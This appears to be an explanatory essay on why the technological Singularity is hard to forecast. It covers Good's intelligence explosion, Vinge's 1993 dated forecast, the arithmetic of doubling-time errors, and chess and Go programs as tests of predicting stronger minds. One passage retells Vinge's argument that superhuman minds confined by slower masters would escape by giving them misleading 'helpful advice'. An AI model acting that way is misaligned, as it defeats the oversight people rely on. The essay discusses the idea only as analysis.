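# Why the Singularity is hard to forecast: exponential growth and the limits of human foresight

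## What the Singularity is, and how doubling affects a forecast

The technological Singularity is the hypothetical future creation of intelligence greater than human, together with the runaway change that many writers expect to follow. Most of them mean a machine intelligence, though some also include people whose minds technology has improved. Researchers have predicted dates for the event since at least 1959. Others argue that nobody can predict the date, for two reasons. First, many of the forecasts rely on exponential growth, which turns a small error in the rate into an enormous error later on. Second, a human forecaster has to guess what a mind more intelligent than any human's will do. The first argument is partly arithmetic, and the result depends on what the forecaster wants to know.

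### Von Neumann and Good

The idea that technology accelerates is older than the computer. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a paper on long-range technological prediction, describes how the American historian Henry Adams generalized the doubling rate of coal extraction into a "Law of Acceleration" for technology in 1904.

The word "singularity" came half a century later. In *John von Neumann*, a memoir of his late friend and fellow mathematician, Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology. He wrote that it seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. The sentence is Ulam's summary, though later authors often treat it as von Neumann's own, and it does not mention thinking machines. In his influential essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*,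 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) read von Neumann as still thinking of ordinary progress.

Ulam also described von Neumann as a forecaster. Von Neumann knew ancient history in astonishing detail and formed his views of the future by what Ulam called "a sort of analytic continuation", after the mathematical technique for extending a function beyond the region where it was first defined. Most of his guesses about the politics that led to the Second World War, and about military events during it, were in Ulam's words "amazingly correct". After 1945 he thought a new calamity was extremely likely and almost immediate, but none came. Ulam suspected that von Neumann took too exclusively rational a view of what causes historical events.

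In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) defined such a machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". In a passage that Vinge quotes at length, Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine would do it better than people do and could design even better machines. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, Good wrote, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

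In 1965 Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the foundation Open Philanthropy, found four forecasts by Good, including this one. In 1959 Good expected a really useful artificial brain in 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he named 1978. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine around 1994, give or take ten years. His central date had moved about 15 years later in the 11 years since his first forecast, although a "really useful" brain and an ultraintelligent machine may not be quite the same thing.

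*The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) gives some of the reasoning behind its forecast. Good proposed starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, engineers could probably then match a human baby, and for a small percentage more, the baby Newton. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it for a larger and more economical successor. Good estimated the cost at about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten, because the human cortex has some ten billion neurons with perhaps a hundred branches each. He accepted that machine intelligence might have an upper limit, but thought this unlikely.

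### The date, the speed and the aftermath

Good addressed more than one of the questions a forecaster might ask: when the event will come, how fast change will then be, and what the world will be like afterwards. He repeatedly predicted the date and was wrong. He was definite about the speed but imprecise. He said development would be "explosive", meaning far faster than in any science before, with medicine making giant strides every month. This claim has not been tested because the event that would start the rapid development has not happened.

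He was not always willing to predict what would happen after the first ultraintelligent machine. In his 1965 paper, he expected such machines to design all the later ones, but asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Three years earlier, he had predicted overpopulation once disease was gone, unemployment caused by cheap robots, and an American and a Russian machine that would meet at a summit conference and decide to merge.

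Forecasts of the date, the speed and the aftermath can be right or wrong independently of each other. Ulam's sentence touches on speed and aftermath but gives no date. Someone could also have good grounds for predicting a date but no idea what would happen afterwards.

### Three schools, and why their strong claims collide

Much writing on the Singularity treats these questions as one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on artificial intelligence, complained about this in a 2007 essay on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supports his work. He sorted the discussion into three schools and identified a modest core claim and a much stronger claim in each.

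The core claim of the accelerating change school, which includes the futurist Ray Kurzweil, is that people's intuitions about change are linear, so they expect about as much change as they have seen in their own lifetimes. But advances in technology help produce further advances, the school argues, so change is faster now than it was 500 years ago, and was faster then than 5,000 years ago. The strong claim is that technological change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive, including artificial intelligence.

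Yudkowsky's example of the event horizon school is Vinge. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that a technology that improves on them will make the future different in kind from the present. Its strong claim is that the future after the creation of a superhuman intelligence is absolutely unpredictable, because a person would have to be at least as smart as that intelligence to know what it would do. The school is named after the event horizon of a black hole, which *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) describes as a boundary beyond which an outside observer can see nothing.

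Yudkowsky named Good and himself as proponents of the intelligence explosion school. Its core claim is that intelligence has always been the source of technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and that the process creates minds vastly more powerful than human ones before physical limits stop it.

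Good's premises don't determine r, the average number of further improvements that each improvement leads to. If r is 0.9, the series 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … adds up to 10, so a single initial improvement yields ten in all before the process dies out. If r stays above 1, the sum has no limit. Good showed at most that the loop exists, not that r is large enough for an explosion.

Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another, but the strong claims tend to contradict one another. His example is a forecaster who makes predictions about 2099 by extending Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computing capacity doubles at a steady rate, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This contradicts the event horizon school, because the forecaster is trying to outguess a superhuman mind. It also contradicts the explosion school, which expects progress to run faster than the old curve once minds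 work at the speed of transistors rather than neurons. The two schools also contradict each other, because the claim that superintelligence will quickly follow is a prediction about a period that the event horizon school calls absolutely unpredictable.

These contradictions all concern what happens after smarter-than-human minds arrive. A forecaster who uses a curve only to date their arrival contradicts neither the explosion school nor the event horizon school. The accelerating change school's strong claim is mainly about the date, the explosion school's is about the speed, and the event horizon school's is about the aftermath. However, exponential growth may also make the date hard to forecast.

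### What a wrong doubling time does

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same factor in each equal period. The computer scientist Ed Felten, a sceptic about the Singularity, gives a simple example in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a blog post from Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP). A bank account that earns 1% a year doubles in about 70 years, and doubles again in the next 70. He puts the doubling time in Moore's law at 18 months, or about 60% growth a year. Over fifty years that makes 33 doublings, which multiply the starting quantity by roughly ten billion.

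Exponential growth is fast, but it never reaches infinity. Some authors nonetheless define the Singularity as growth that does. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), for example, speaks of "infinite progress in finite time". As Felten points out, the doubling time would then have to shrink towards zero, as it did in a 1960 equation for world population that reached infinity in November 2026. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) calls this a "strong" singularity and distinguishes it from a "weak" one, in which machine intelligence merely exceeds human intelligence. Many proponents, as *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) notes, argue only for exponential growth, and that requires only a constant doubling time.

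Write x0 for the quantity today and d for the doubling time. After t years the quantity is

x(t) = x0 · 2^(t/d).

Now let a forecaster believe in a doubling time d′ when the true one is d. The forecast level differs from the real one by a factor of

2^(t/d′ − t/d),

and this factor itself grows exponentially with t. People who say that exponential growth magnifies small errors are right about this quantity.

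To get a date, turn the formula round and solve for the time T at which the quantity reaches some threshold X, the level at which the forecaster expects the event:

T = d · log2(X/x0).

The logarithm is the number of doublings between today's level and the threshold, and d is the time each doubling takes. T is the product of the two, so if d is a third too long, T is also a third too long, however many doublings remain.

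An error in the doubling time affects a forecast of how much a quantity will grow far more than a forecast of when it will reach a given level. A quantity that doubles every 18 months doubles 20 times in 30 years and grows by a factor of about 1,000,000. If it doubles every 24 months, it doubles only 15 times and grows by a factor of about 33,000. The annual growth rates are 59% and 41%, yet the levels after 30 years differ 32-fold. A million-fold gain takes 30 years at the faster rate and 40 at the slower one, so a forecaster who assumes the wrong rate misses the date by a decade.

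| Doubling time | Gain after 30 years | Year of a million-fold gain | Delay if the threshold is 1,000 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | about 1,100,000,000 | 20 | 10 years |
| 18 months | about 1,000,000 | 30 | 15 years |
| 24 months | about 33,000 | 40 | 20 years |

The last column concerns a different mistake. Suppose the forecaster has the doubling time right but the threshold wrong, and the event really needs k times as much of the quantity. Since log2(kX/x0) is log2(X/x0) + log2(k), the date slips by

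d · log2(k).

Reaching a threshold twice as high takes one more doubling, and a threshold 1,000 times as high takes about ten more, or 15 years at 18 months per doubling. The same formula applies to a mistake about today's level, because the number of doublings depends only on the ratio of X to x0.

A thousand-fold error in the threshold shifts the forecast date so little because the doubling time is short. Felten mentions that an economy growing at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years. If a forecast depended on the size of such an economy, the same error would shift the date by about 230 years.

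### Two conditions

This reasoning helps only if reaching the threshold actually brings the event about. If machine intelligence depends on an idea that nobody has had yet, T is only the date at which computers become very fast. Good's forecasts may have had this problem. According to Felten, computing capacity kept doubling for about fifty years, including decades in which Good expected his machine, but the machine did not appear. This case is only suggestive, because Good offered his dates as guesses and did not derive them from a growth curve.

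The doubling time must also hold until the threshold is reached, which takes longer if the threshold is further away. Vinge reported that participants at a 1992 workshop disagreed about the computing power of the human brain. One minority thought the largest computers of the day were within three orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of it, while another thought they might fall short by as many as ten. At 18 months per doubling, the gap closes by about 2007 on the lower figure and in about 2042 on the higher one, so a ten-million-fold disagreement shifts the date by only 35 years if doubling continues. But Vinge expected that if the higher figure was right, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s and the Singularity might never come.

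Such a levelling is hard to predict from past data, because a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and flattens out at a ceiling, looks almost exactly like an exponential while it is far below that ceiling. When the exponential is at 1% of the ceiling, the logistic curve is only about 1% below it, a gap smaller than the noise in most measurements. At that point the exponential is less than seven doublings from the ceiling, or about ten years if each doubling takes 18 months. If the threshold is above the ceiling, the formula still gives a date, even though the quantity will never reach the threshold.

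The doubling time could also shorten. If Good was right about machines that design machines, this should happen once machines take over the design work, perhaps well before they surpass people at everything. The Singularity would then come sooner than the old curve implies. How much sooner would depend on how much of the work the machines do and how much faster they do it.

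## Vinge's 1993 forecast: a date, and nothing beyond it

In the 1960s Vernor Vinge wanted to write a story about the first human being with amplified intelligence. He had already sold "Bookworm, Run!", which *Analog* published in 1966 and whose hero is a chimpanzee raised to human intelligence (Vinge, 2005). Vinge thought the human sequel was the important story, but *Analog*'s editor, John W. Campbell, rejected it, telling him, "You can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

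A writer can imagine a chimpanzee with a human mind by copying their own, but nobody has a model for a mind above the human level. Vinge turned this difficulty into a forecast in January 1983, in an opinion piece for the magazine *Omni*. He calls the piece his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. In *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity* (2012), Nikola Danaylov, who runs a blog on the subject, credits the piece with the first use of the word in its present technological sense.

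Vinge made the full argument in March 1993, in a paper he gave at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. He reported that other science fiction writers had by then run into Campbell's problem. When they tried to work out in detail what technology might do, they "felt an opaque wall across the future". Earlier writers could place the incomprehensible millions of years away, but now even an empire of a few planets seemed to belong to a time after humans. Vinge told Salon (1999) that when he started writing in the early 1960s, it was easy to have ideas that didn't happen for 20 or 30 years. He set his 1999 novel in a future where computers had never become sentient, and said the pace of real events had forced this choice on him.

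### From a hardware curve to a wall

Vinge named four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise. A computer might "wake up", or a large network might do so together with its users. People might become so closely linked to computers that they counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. The first three depend largely on better computer hardware, whose progress had followed what he called an "amazingly steady curve" for decades. He based his date largely on this trend.

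The curve leads first to a computer as powerful as a human brain, and Vinge thought it probably foolish to expect a machine of human intelligence before then. Most participants at a 1992 workshop he cited accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that such hardware was ten to forty years away (between 2002 and 2032). The software would probably take longer. Vinge expected false starts and a lot of experimenting, so he thought the first self-aware machines would run on hardware substantially more powerful than a human brain.

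Vinge thought that once people could build a machine as intelligent as themselves, they could soon build a more intelligent one, or have the machine do it. In *Singular Visionary* (Kelly, 1995), an interview for *Wired* magazine, he called this step "only a small leap", though he asserted the point more than he argued for it. Good's loop would then begin, and still more intelligent minds would arrive at shorter and shorter intervals. Vinge called this "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

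Vinge did not expect governments to interrupt the sequence. He argued that each advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a country that banned it would only ensure that someone else got it first. His forecast date depends on this assumption, because an effective ban would stop hardware from improving before it reached the threshold.

Vinge explained why progress should speed up so much by comparing human foresight with natural selection. Animals can adapt, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests every variation on living creatures. In his words, "the world acts as its own simulator". People can run the test in their heads. Someone who wonders whether a river is too deep to wade can imagine drowning and look for a bridge, while a species adapts to the same danger through the deaths of some of its members. Vinge thought that imagining outcomes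 lets people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. Machines that ran such simulations much faster than a brain would open a gap as wide as the one between humans and other animals.

The comparison makes a large acceleration plausible because something similar has happened once before, but one case is weak evidence of how large the next acceleration would be. Vinge acknowledged this when he wrote about the weeks after the event: "I have only analogies to point to".

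### Faster minds and better minds

A mind could surpass a human mind simply by running faster. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do, so that a year for the prisoners is about 32 seconds for the masters. Over a few years of their own time, Vinge argued, the prisoners would come up with "helpful advice" that would also set them free. He was replying to the engineer Eric Drexler, who thought people could confine superhuman machines and safely use their results.

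Vinge called this kind of speed "weak superhumanity". He guessed that such a mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, which at a million to one means tens of thousands of years of thought. "Strong superhumanity" would be a better mind, which he found hard to describe. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach a single human insight in a thousand years of living as a dog. He allowed that clever rewiring of the dog's mind might change the answer.

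Vinge complained that most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind, a mind like ours but faster. But his own comparison with natural selection is mostly about speed, so it mainly supports weak superhumanity. His claim that we can't see past the Singularity depends on the strong kind, a mind that can think in ways ours can't. People could not keep up with a human mind that ran a million times faster, but they might still recognise what it wanted and follow its reasoning afterwards, as a slow student follows a proof. With a strongly superhuman mind, they would be more like a dog, which can't follow a proof at any speed. Vinge's arguments that progress will be very fast and that the result will be incomprehensible therefore rest on different ideas of a superhuman mind, and the first could be right even if the second is wrong.

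Vinge also wrote more about what might follow the Singularity than the image of a wall suggests. He thought strongly superhuman minds would probably communicate much faster than speech allows, and might copy and merge parts of themselves or enlarge and shrink their self-awareness to fit a problem. He concluded that the classical ideas of good and evil would not fit the new era, because they assume separate and unchanging minds. He considered human extinction possible. He also expected minds of roughly human ability to still do some of the dull work.

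Whether these vague predictions contradict the wall depends on how unpredictable Vinge thought later events would be, and his wording varied. He told Kelly that things beyond the Singularity are "completely unknowable", but in the 2005 notes for Accelerating Change he wrote only that they are "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before". In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, a talk to the Long Now Foundation, Vinge (2007) called later events as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm". If that is literally true, his remarks on bandwidth and merging minds are worthless, though the milder 2005 wording is compatible with them.

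### Trusting the curve only as far as the Singularity

Vinge used a trend to date the Singularity, then told his readers to discard their models once it arrives. These positions are consistent if the trend depends on who does the designing, although it looks as if he chose the evidence to suit his conclusion. A relay runner's past lap times are good evidence of when she will hand over the baton, but not of how fast the next runner will go.

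In his 1993 paper, Vinge expected progress to become much more rapid "when greater-than-human intelligence drives progress", which implies that the earlier rate depended on humans doing the design work. The record of the past few decades is therefore a guide to the next few years only while humans still do that work.

The handover of design work from engineers to machines would be gradual. Vinge thought the hardware curve would level off if engineers failed to automate enough of that work, so machines were already contributing to the trend in 1993. If their contribution grows, the curve could steepen before the handover is complete.

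The relay argument also proves less than Vinge claimed. It shows that nobody should extend the old hardware curve past the handover. A forecaster might still learn something about the aftermath from other evidence, such as the physical limits on any computer or the goals that people gave the first machines. To rule this out, Vinge needs the separate premise that a less intelligent mind cannot foresee what a more intelligent one will do, and facts about hardware neither support nor refute that premise.

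Vinge was least certain about the speed of the change. In 1993 he expected it to be faster than any technical revolution so far, and he wondered what the world would be like "a month or two (or a day or two)" later. In his 2003 annotations to the essay, which an anthology printed as part of *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), he distinguished a "hard takeoff", in which the transition to superhuman control takes a few hundred hours, from a "soft takeoff" that takes decades or perhaps more than a century. A transition that lasts a century is hard to reconcile with his 1993 expectation. Vinge thought the difference mattered a great deal in practice, because people could plan for a soft takeoff but hardly for a hard one.

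By then he had also become warier of extrapolation. In a talk at the USENIX conference that April, Vinge (2005) advised computer professionals, "Don't buy a trend extrapolation, however sophisticated." He recommended working out several credible scenarios and watching for symptoms of each. Three of his own four scenarios matched possible paths of an exponential curve, which could collapse, level off, or continue long enough to produce the Singularity. He still considered the Singularity the most likely non-disastrous future, though "not at all a sure thing", as he put it a few months later.

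### Platt's complaint and the signs to watch

The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to Vinge that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like his for thirty years. A forecast that something will happen "within thirty years" can never fail if people keep repeating it, because each repetition moves the deadline. Good's receding dates show how this can happen. Vinge named calendar years to avoid this "relative-time ambiguity", writing that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

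This was an improvement, but the forecast was still imprecise. Vinge also wrote in the paper that he believed the event would happen within thirty years, or by 2023, which is seven years before his window closes in 2030. He attached no probability to "surprised", so an arrival in 2035 would count against his forecast without showing how wrong it had been. In 2003 he wrote that he still found the range reasonable. In Kelly's interview, he gave a looser deadline of 50 years, or about 2045. He said the Singularity would happen within that time if his ideas were true, and that if they were false, 50 years would probably be enough to show in detail why it can't happen.

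He also described the signs people should see along the way. Automation would take over higher and higher levels of work, until only a small and shrinking elite did the truly productive jobs and the old predictions of technological unemployment came true. Other artists would begin to share the science fiction writers' trouble. He had heard comic book writers worry about how to create spectacular effects once ordinary technology could produce anything visible. Radical ideas would spread faster and soon seem ordinary. When he began writing, new ideas took decades to reach the wider culture. By 1993 the delay seemed more like eighteen months, though he admitted that he might just be losing his imagination with age.

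When Kelly asked whether he saw any evidence that a singularity was coming, Vinge mentioned none of this and pointed instead to the absence of visible aliens. He suggested that other civilizations might have become so strange that nobody could interact with them. This is a poor sign to watch, because we would also see no aliens if there were no other civilizations.

Vinge is more precise about the signs that the Singularity will not happen. In the 1993 paper he mentions the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle, who had argued that machines cannot think. If they were right, he expected hardware performance to level off in the early 2000s, as it also would if the brain were far more powerful than supposed. In his 2003 notes he added what he had come to regard as the strongest argument against the Singularity, that people might build powerful enough hardware but never manage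 to organize it into a superhuman mind. He put this as a half-serious law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the maximum possible effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware.

Write H for the hardware's effectiveness, E for the most that software can achieve with it, and c for a constant. The law is then

E = c · log2(H).

If the hardware starts at H0 and doubles every d years, H after t years is H0 · 2^(t/d), and so

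E = c · log2(H0) + c · t/d.

Hardware grows exponentially here, but the ceiling on software rises linearly, by c with each doubling of hardware. If hardware doubles every 18 months, it grows a million-fold in thirty years, while the software ceiling rises by only 20c. A forecaster who knew both the doubling time and the brain's computing power exactly could still wait indefinitely for a thinking machine.

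In the 2007 talk Vinge imagined how such a world would come about, with elderly nerds in 2040 wandering around their retirement homes and asking where the Singularity is. He called the early years the "Age of Failed Dreams". Companies attempt larger and larger software projects to exploit the new hardware, and the projects fail so badly that no amount of money can disguise it. Some of the failures are spectacular because the systems are fully automated. Human flight controllers occasionally let two aircraft collide, but a bug in a fully automatic system could bring a dozen to the same point at once. Customers then stop asking for faster chips that nobody can use properly, and manufacturers slow their schedules. Moore's law fails even though engineers have not reached any obvious physical barrier. Research in materials science also stagnates, partly because it relied on each new generation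 of computers. Data storage, which has a simple and regular structure, keeps improving longest.

Vinge's 1993 argument assumes that hardware improves steadily and intelligence follows from it, but in the Age of Failed Dreams scenario, the lack of intelligent software eventually stops hardware progress. A date forecast from the hardware curve could therefore be wrong because the curve doesn't account for software.

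### The window in October 2026

More than four-fifths of the window has passed, leaving a little over four years. The thirty-year mark passed in 2023 without a machine that people generally accept as more intelligent than humans. Vinge died in March 2024.

The hardware curve did not level off in the early 2000s, so the future Vinge described in case the brain was far more powerful than assumed did not arrive on schedule. In 2003 he had picked out two trends to watch, progress with large software projects and progress in applying biological models to very large parallel systems. Progress on the second has strongly supported his forecast. The leading AI systems of 2026 are artificial neural networks, whose design loosely follows the connections between brain cells, and engineers train them on examples instead of writing out every rule. In his USENIX talk, Vinge had listed neural nets and "programming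 as an exercise in training/teaching" among the features of software near the Singularity. He had also expected such software to use enormous computing resources.

Neural networks also write a good deal of computer code, whereas in the Age of Failed Dreams software still comes from conventional software engineering. That scenario therefore looks less likely than it did in 2007, though progress could still stall later.

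The social signs are harder to interpret. The idea of the Singularity is now common, at least among people who write about the future. Danaylov, who blogs about the Singularity and so is not a neutral source, claimed in 2012 that anyone who takes a long view either writes about it or has to justify leaving it out. Automation has reached skilled work such as programming, but the mass unemployment that Vinge foresaw has not followed. Vinge never said how much automation, or how fast a spread of ideas, would show that the Singularity was close. The same signs could appear even if AI became very useful and then stopped improving.

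Vinge expected the event that triggered the Singularity to surprise even the researchers involved, who would protest that all their earlier models had been "catatonic" and that they had only been adjusting some parameters.

At the end of 2030, people may still disagree about whether the forecast came true. In 1993 Vinge thought that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get the highest possible score on any existing written intelligence test. He didn't count that pair as the Singularity, so test scores alone can't settle the matter, and he proposed no other measurement. The best check is whether progress becomes much faster as new minds design their successors, as he expected. If nothing of the kind has begun by 2031, his forecast has failed. But as he described it in September 2005, a soft takeoff might have a beginning and an end that people still argue about.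 In that case, they could not say with confidence whether it had begun in time.

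## Chess and Go programs: predicting the result but not the moves

Vinge's claim that nobody can see past the Singularity depends on the premise that a less intelligent mind cannot foresee what a more intelligent one will do. No mind of the kind he imagined exists to test this on. But computers have played chess better than any person since the late 1990s, and Go since about 2016, so people can compare their predictions with what the stronger player did in these games.

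### Why nobody can predict every move

Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, lost a match to the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1996 and won the rematch in 1997. The argument that no weaker player could have predicted its play goes like this:

1. A forecaster who could predict Deep Blue's exact move in every position could play that move too.
2. A forecaster who played Deep Blue's move in every position would play as well as Deep Blue.
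3. The forecaster does not play as well as Deep Blue.
4. So the forecaster cannot predict Deep Blue's exact move in every position.

*Vinge's Principle*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in mathematics and AI, states the general rule that in a domain too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. The condition about perfect play excludes games like tic-tac-toe, where anyone who has learned to force a draw already plays as well as a machine could.

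As a reader of the entry objected, a person with enough time could work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper and get every move right. But Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person checking one position a second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search. The principle therefore applies to forecasters who work without a machine and have to finish before the game ends. Someone with another Deep Blue could predict the first one's moves, though they might not understand any of them.

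The argument rules out predicting every move, but a forecaster could still predict most of them. In an experiment described in *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020), the chess program Stockfish played itself for 20 moves in each of 100 games, then searched for the best next move in the resulting positions, with a limit on how many positions it could examine. Once the limit passed about half a million, doubling it changed the chosen move only about 5% of the time, so a program with half the limit would have predicted about 95% of the stronger version's moves. The same paper estimates that a player who finds a better move than the opponent 5% of the time, and never a worse one, wins 60 to 70% of the games, so a forecaster could predict 95% of a player's moves and still lose most games to that player.

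### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its next move, but they knew that it would search for moves that led to a win. The better people think a program plays, the less sure they are of its next move and the more sure they are that it will win. Yudkowsky calls this Vingean uncertainty.

Suppose you are playing Deep Blue, and before each of its moves you write down a probability for every legal move. If there are 20 legal moves and you have no idea which it will choose, you can give each one 5%. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using your probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but you should expect a much easier game against RandomBlue.

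The chance that a player wins from a given position is

P(win) = Σ P(m) · P(win | m),

where the sum runs over the legal moves m, P(m) is the probability that the player chooses m, and P(win | m) is the probability that the player wins after choosing it. RandomBlue copies your values of P(m), so these are the same for both players. The difference is in P(win | m).

Suppose one legal move appears to give away Deep Blue's queen. You put the chance that Deep Blue plays it at 2% rather than zero, because it might be a sacrifice too deep for you to follow. Deep Blue will play the move only if its search shows that the sacrifice works, so if it plays the move, you should expect to lose. RandomBlue plays the move 2% of the time whether or not the sacrifice works. If it faced such a choice on each of 40 turns, it would give up its queen in about 55% of games, usually for nothing.

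Deep Blue's choice of move depends on facts about the position that you have not worked out. You know the rules and can see the board, so you could in principle deduce them all, but nobody has the time. The probabilities you assign to its possible moves leave out your belief that Deep Blue has worked out more of these facts than you have.

The same reasoning applies to Good's loop, in which machines design better machines. Arbital points out that whoever approves the design of a more intelligent successor has to do so without knowing exactly what it will do. This would apply to a superhuman machine just as it did to Deep Blue's programmers. The designer can still have good reasons to expect a certain result if it knows what the successor is trying to achieve and how well it searches.

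### Forecasting the winner from ratings

Chess players already forecast results without predicting moves. Under the rating system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised, a player whose rating is D points higher than the opponent's has an expected score of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half. Equal ratings give 0.5. A gap of 400 points gives 1/(1 + 1/10), or about 0.91. Over several games the forecast becomes safer still. If there are no draws and each game is independent, a player with a 91% chance in each game wins at least three out of five more than 99% of the time.

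The formula doesn't include the moves, so someone who has never learned how a knight moves could use it. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* objects that ratings are a poor way to compare very unequal players. A player who wins every game might be twice as good as the opponent or a million times as good, and the results would be the same. This makes it hard to measure superhuman skill with ratings, but they can still be used to predict who will win.

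The formula needs ratings, which come from past games. Deep Blue scored two points out of six in 1996, which corresponds to a rating about 120 points below Kasparov's. A forecaster who relied on that match would have picked the wrong winner in 1997, because IBM had improved the machine in between. Deep Blue won the rematch 3½ to 2½, which implies a rating lead of less than 60 points, but six games are too few to measure such a small lead with any confidence.

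Go players made this mistake in 2016. AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, had beaten the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. Its next opponent was Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, who expected to win 5–0 or 4–1. Many other professionals studied the games against Fan Hui and also expected Lee to win. AlphaGo won 4–1. The professionals may well have judged the October games correctly, but the program had kept training for the five months since then.

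AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee became famous. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an exceptionally strong and novel idea that surprised both the commentators and Lee. A spectator who thought AlphaGo was weaker than Lee had reason to suspect a mistake, as they would with RandomBlue, while one who thought it was stronger had reason to suspect that it had found a good move they had missed.

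Unlike the Go professionals, someone forecasting what happens after the Singularity already knows who is stronger, because the question assumes that a more intelligent mind exists. Someone forecasting when such a mind will arrive doesn't know this and, like the professionals, can rely on an outdated estimate of the machines' strength if the machines improve faster than people can assess them.

### Whether people can learn the moves afterwards

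Vingean uncertainty leaves open whether people could understand a stronger player's move after seeing it. Vinge thought this was what distinguished a better mind from one that was only faster.

AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) nevertheless found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the patterns that emerged inside the program as it trained. Schut and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, looked for ideas that AlphaZero uses and people don't, then tried to teach them to grandmasters.

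AlphaZero's neural network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction v in the space of these lists. To find one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines that it had considered and rejected. If z⁺ and z⁻ are the lists for the preferred and the rejected line after t moves, they looked for the v that makes

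‖v‖₁ as small as possible, subject to v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every t.

The first part keeps the sum of the absolute values of v's entries small, which tends to leave most of them at zero and so discards irrelevant information. The second part requires the concept to be at least as present in the preferred line as in the rejected one at every step. For plans that work by avoiding something, the concept must instead be at most as present in the preferred line.

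The researchers tested whether each direction could be taught by training an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept and checking whether it then played better in other positions of the same kind. This test removed 97.6% of the directions. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because the patterns in AlphaZero's games accounted for those concepts no better than the patterns in human games did.

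The pupils were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts. In the first phase they looked for the best move in four positions per concept. In the second they saw the same positions with AlphaZero's continuation, but no explanation in words. In the third they tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Moves that matched AlphaZero's before teaching | After teaching |
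|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The first column is close to a direct test of Vinge's principle. Some of the best human players in history found AlphaZero's move in only a quarter of the positions. They would presumably do better in ordinary positions, because Schut and colleagues searched for concepts where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move.

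The improvement is encouraging, but the evidence for it is not very strong. Results rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2, an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12 for this average, but the variation between concepts implies a standard error of at least 0.3. No comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, and the later puzzles may have been easier. The grandmasters may also simply have learned to look for strange moves, a possibility Schut and colleagues mention. They call the experiment a proof of concept. They had already discarded nearly all of the candidate concepts, so the result is also weak evidence of how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

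In one of the positions, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the black king, so four moves later White could give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better. Without the pawn move, White would have been lost. A reader who plays chess can follow this explanation, though even a world champion did not find the idea.

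So people can at least sometimes follow a superhuman chess program's play when they study it at their own pace, whereas no dog could follow a proof. However, AlphaZero is superhuman only at board games whose rules people invented.

### From the board to the world

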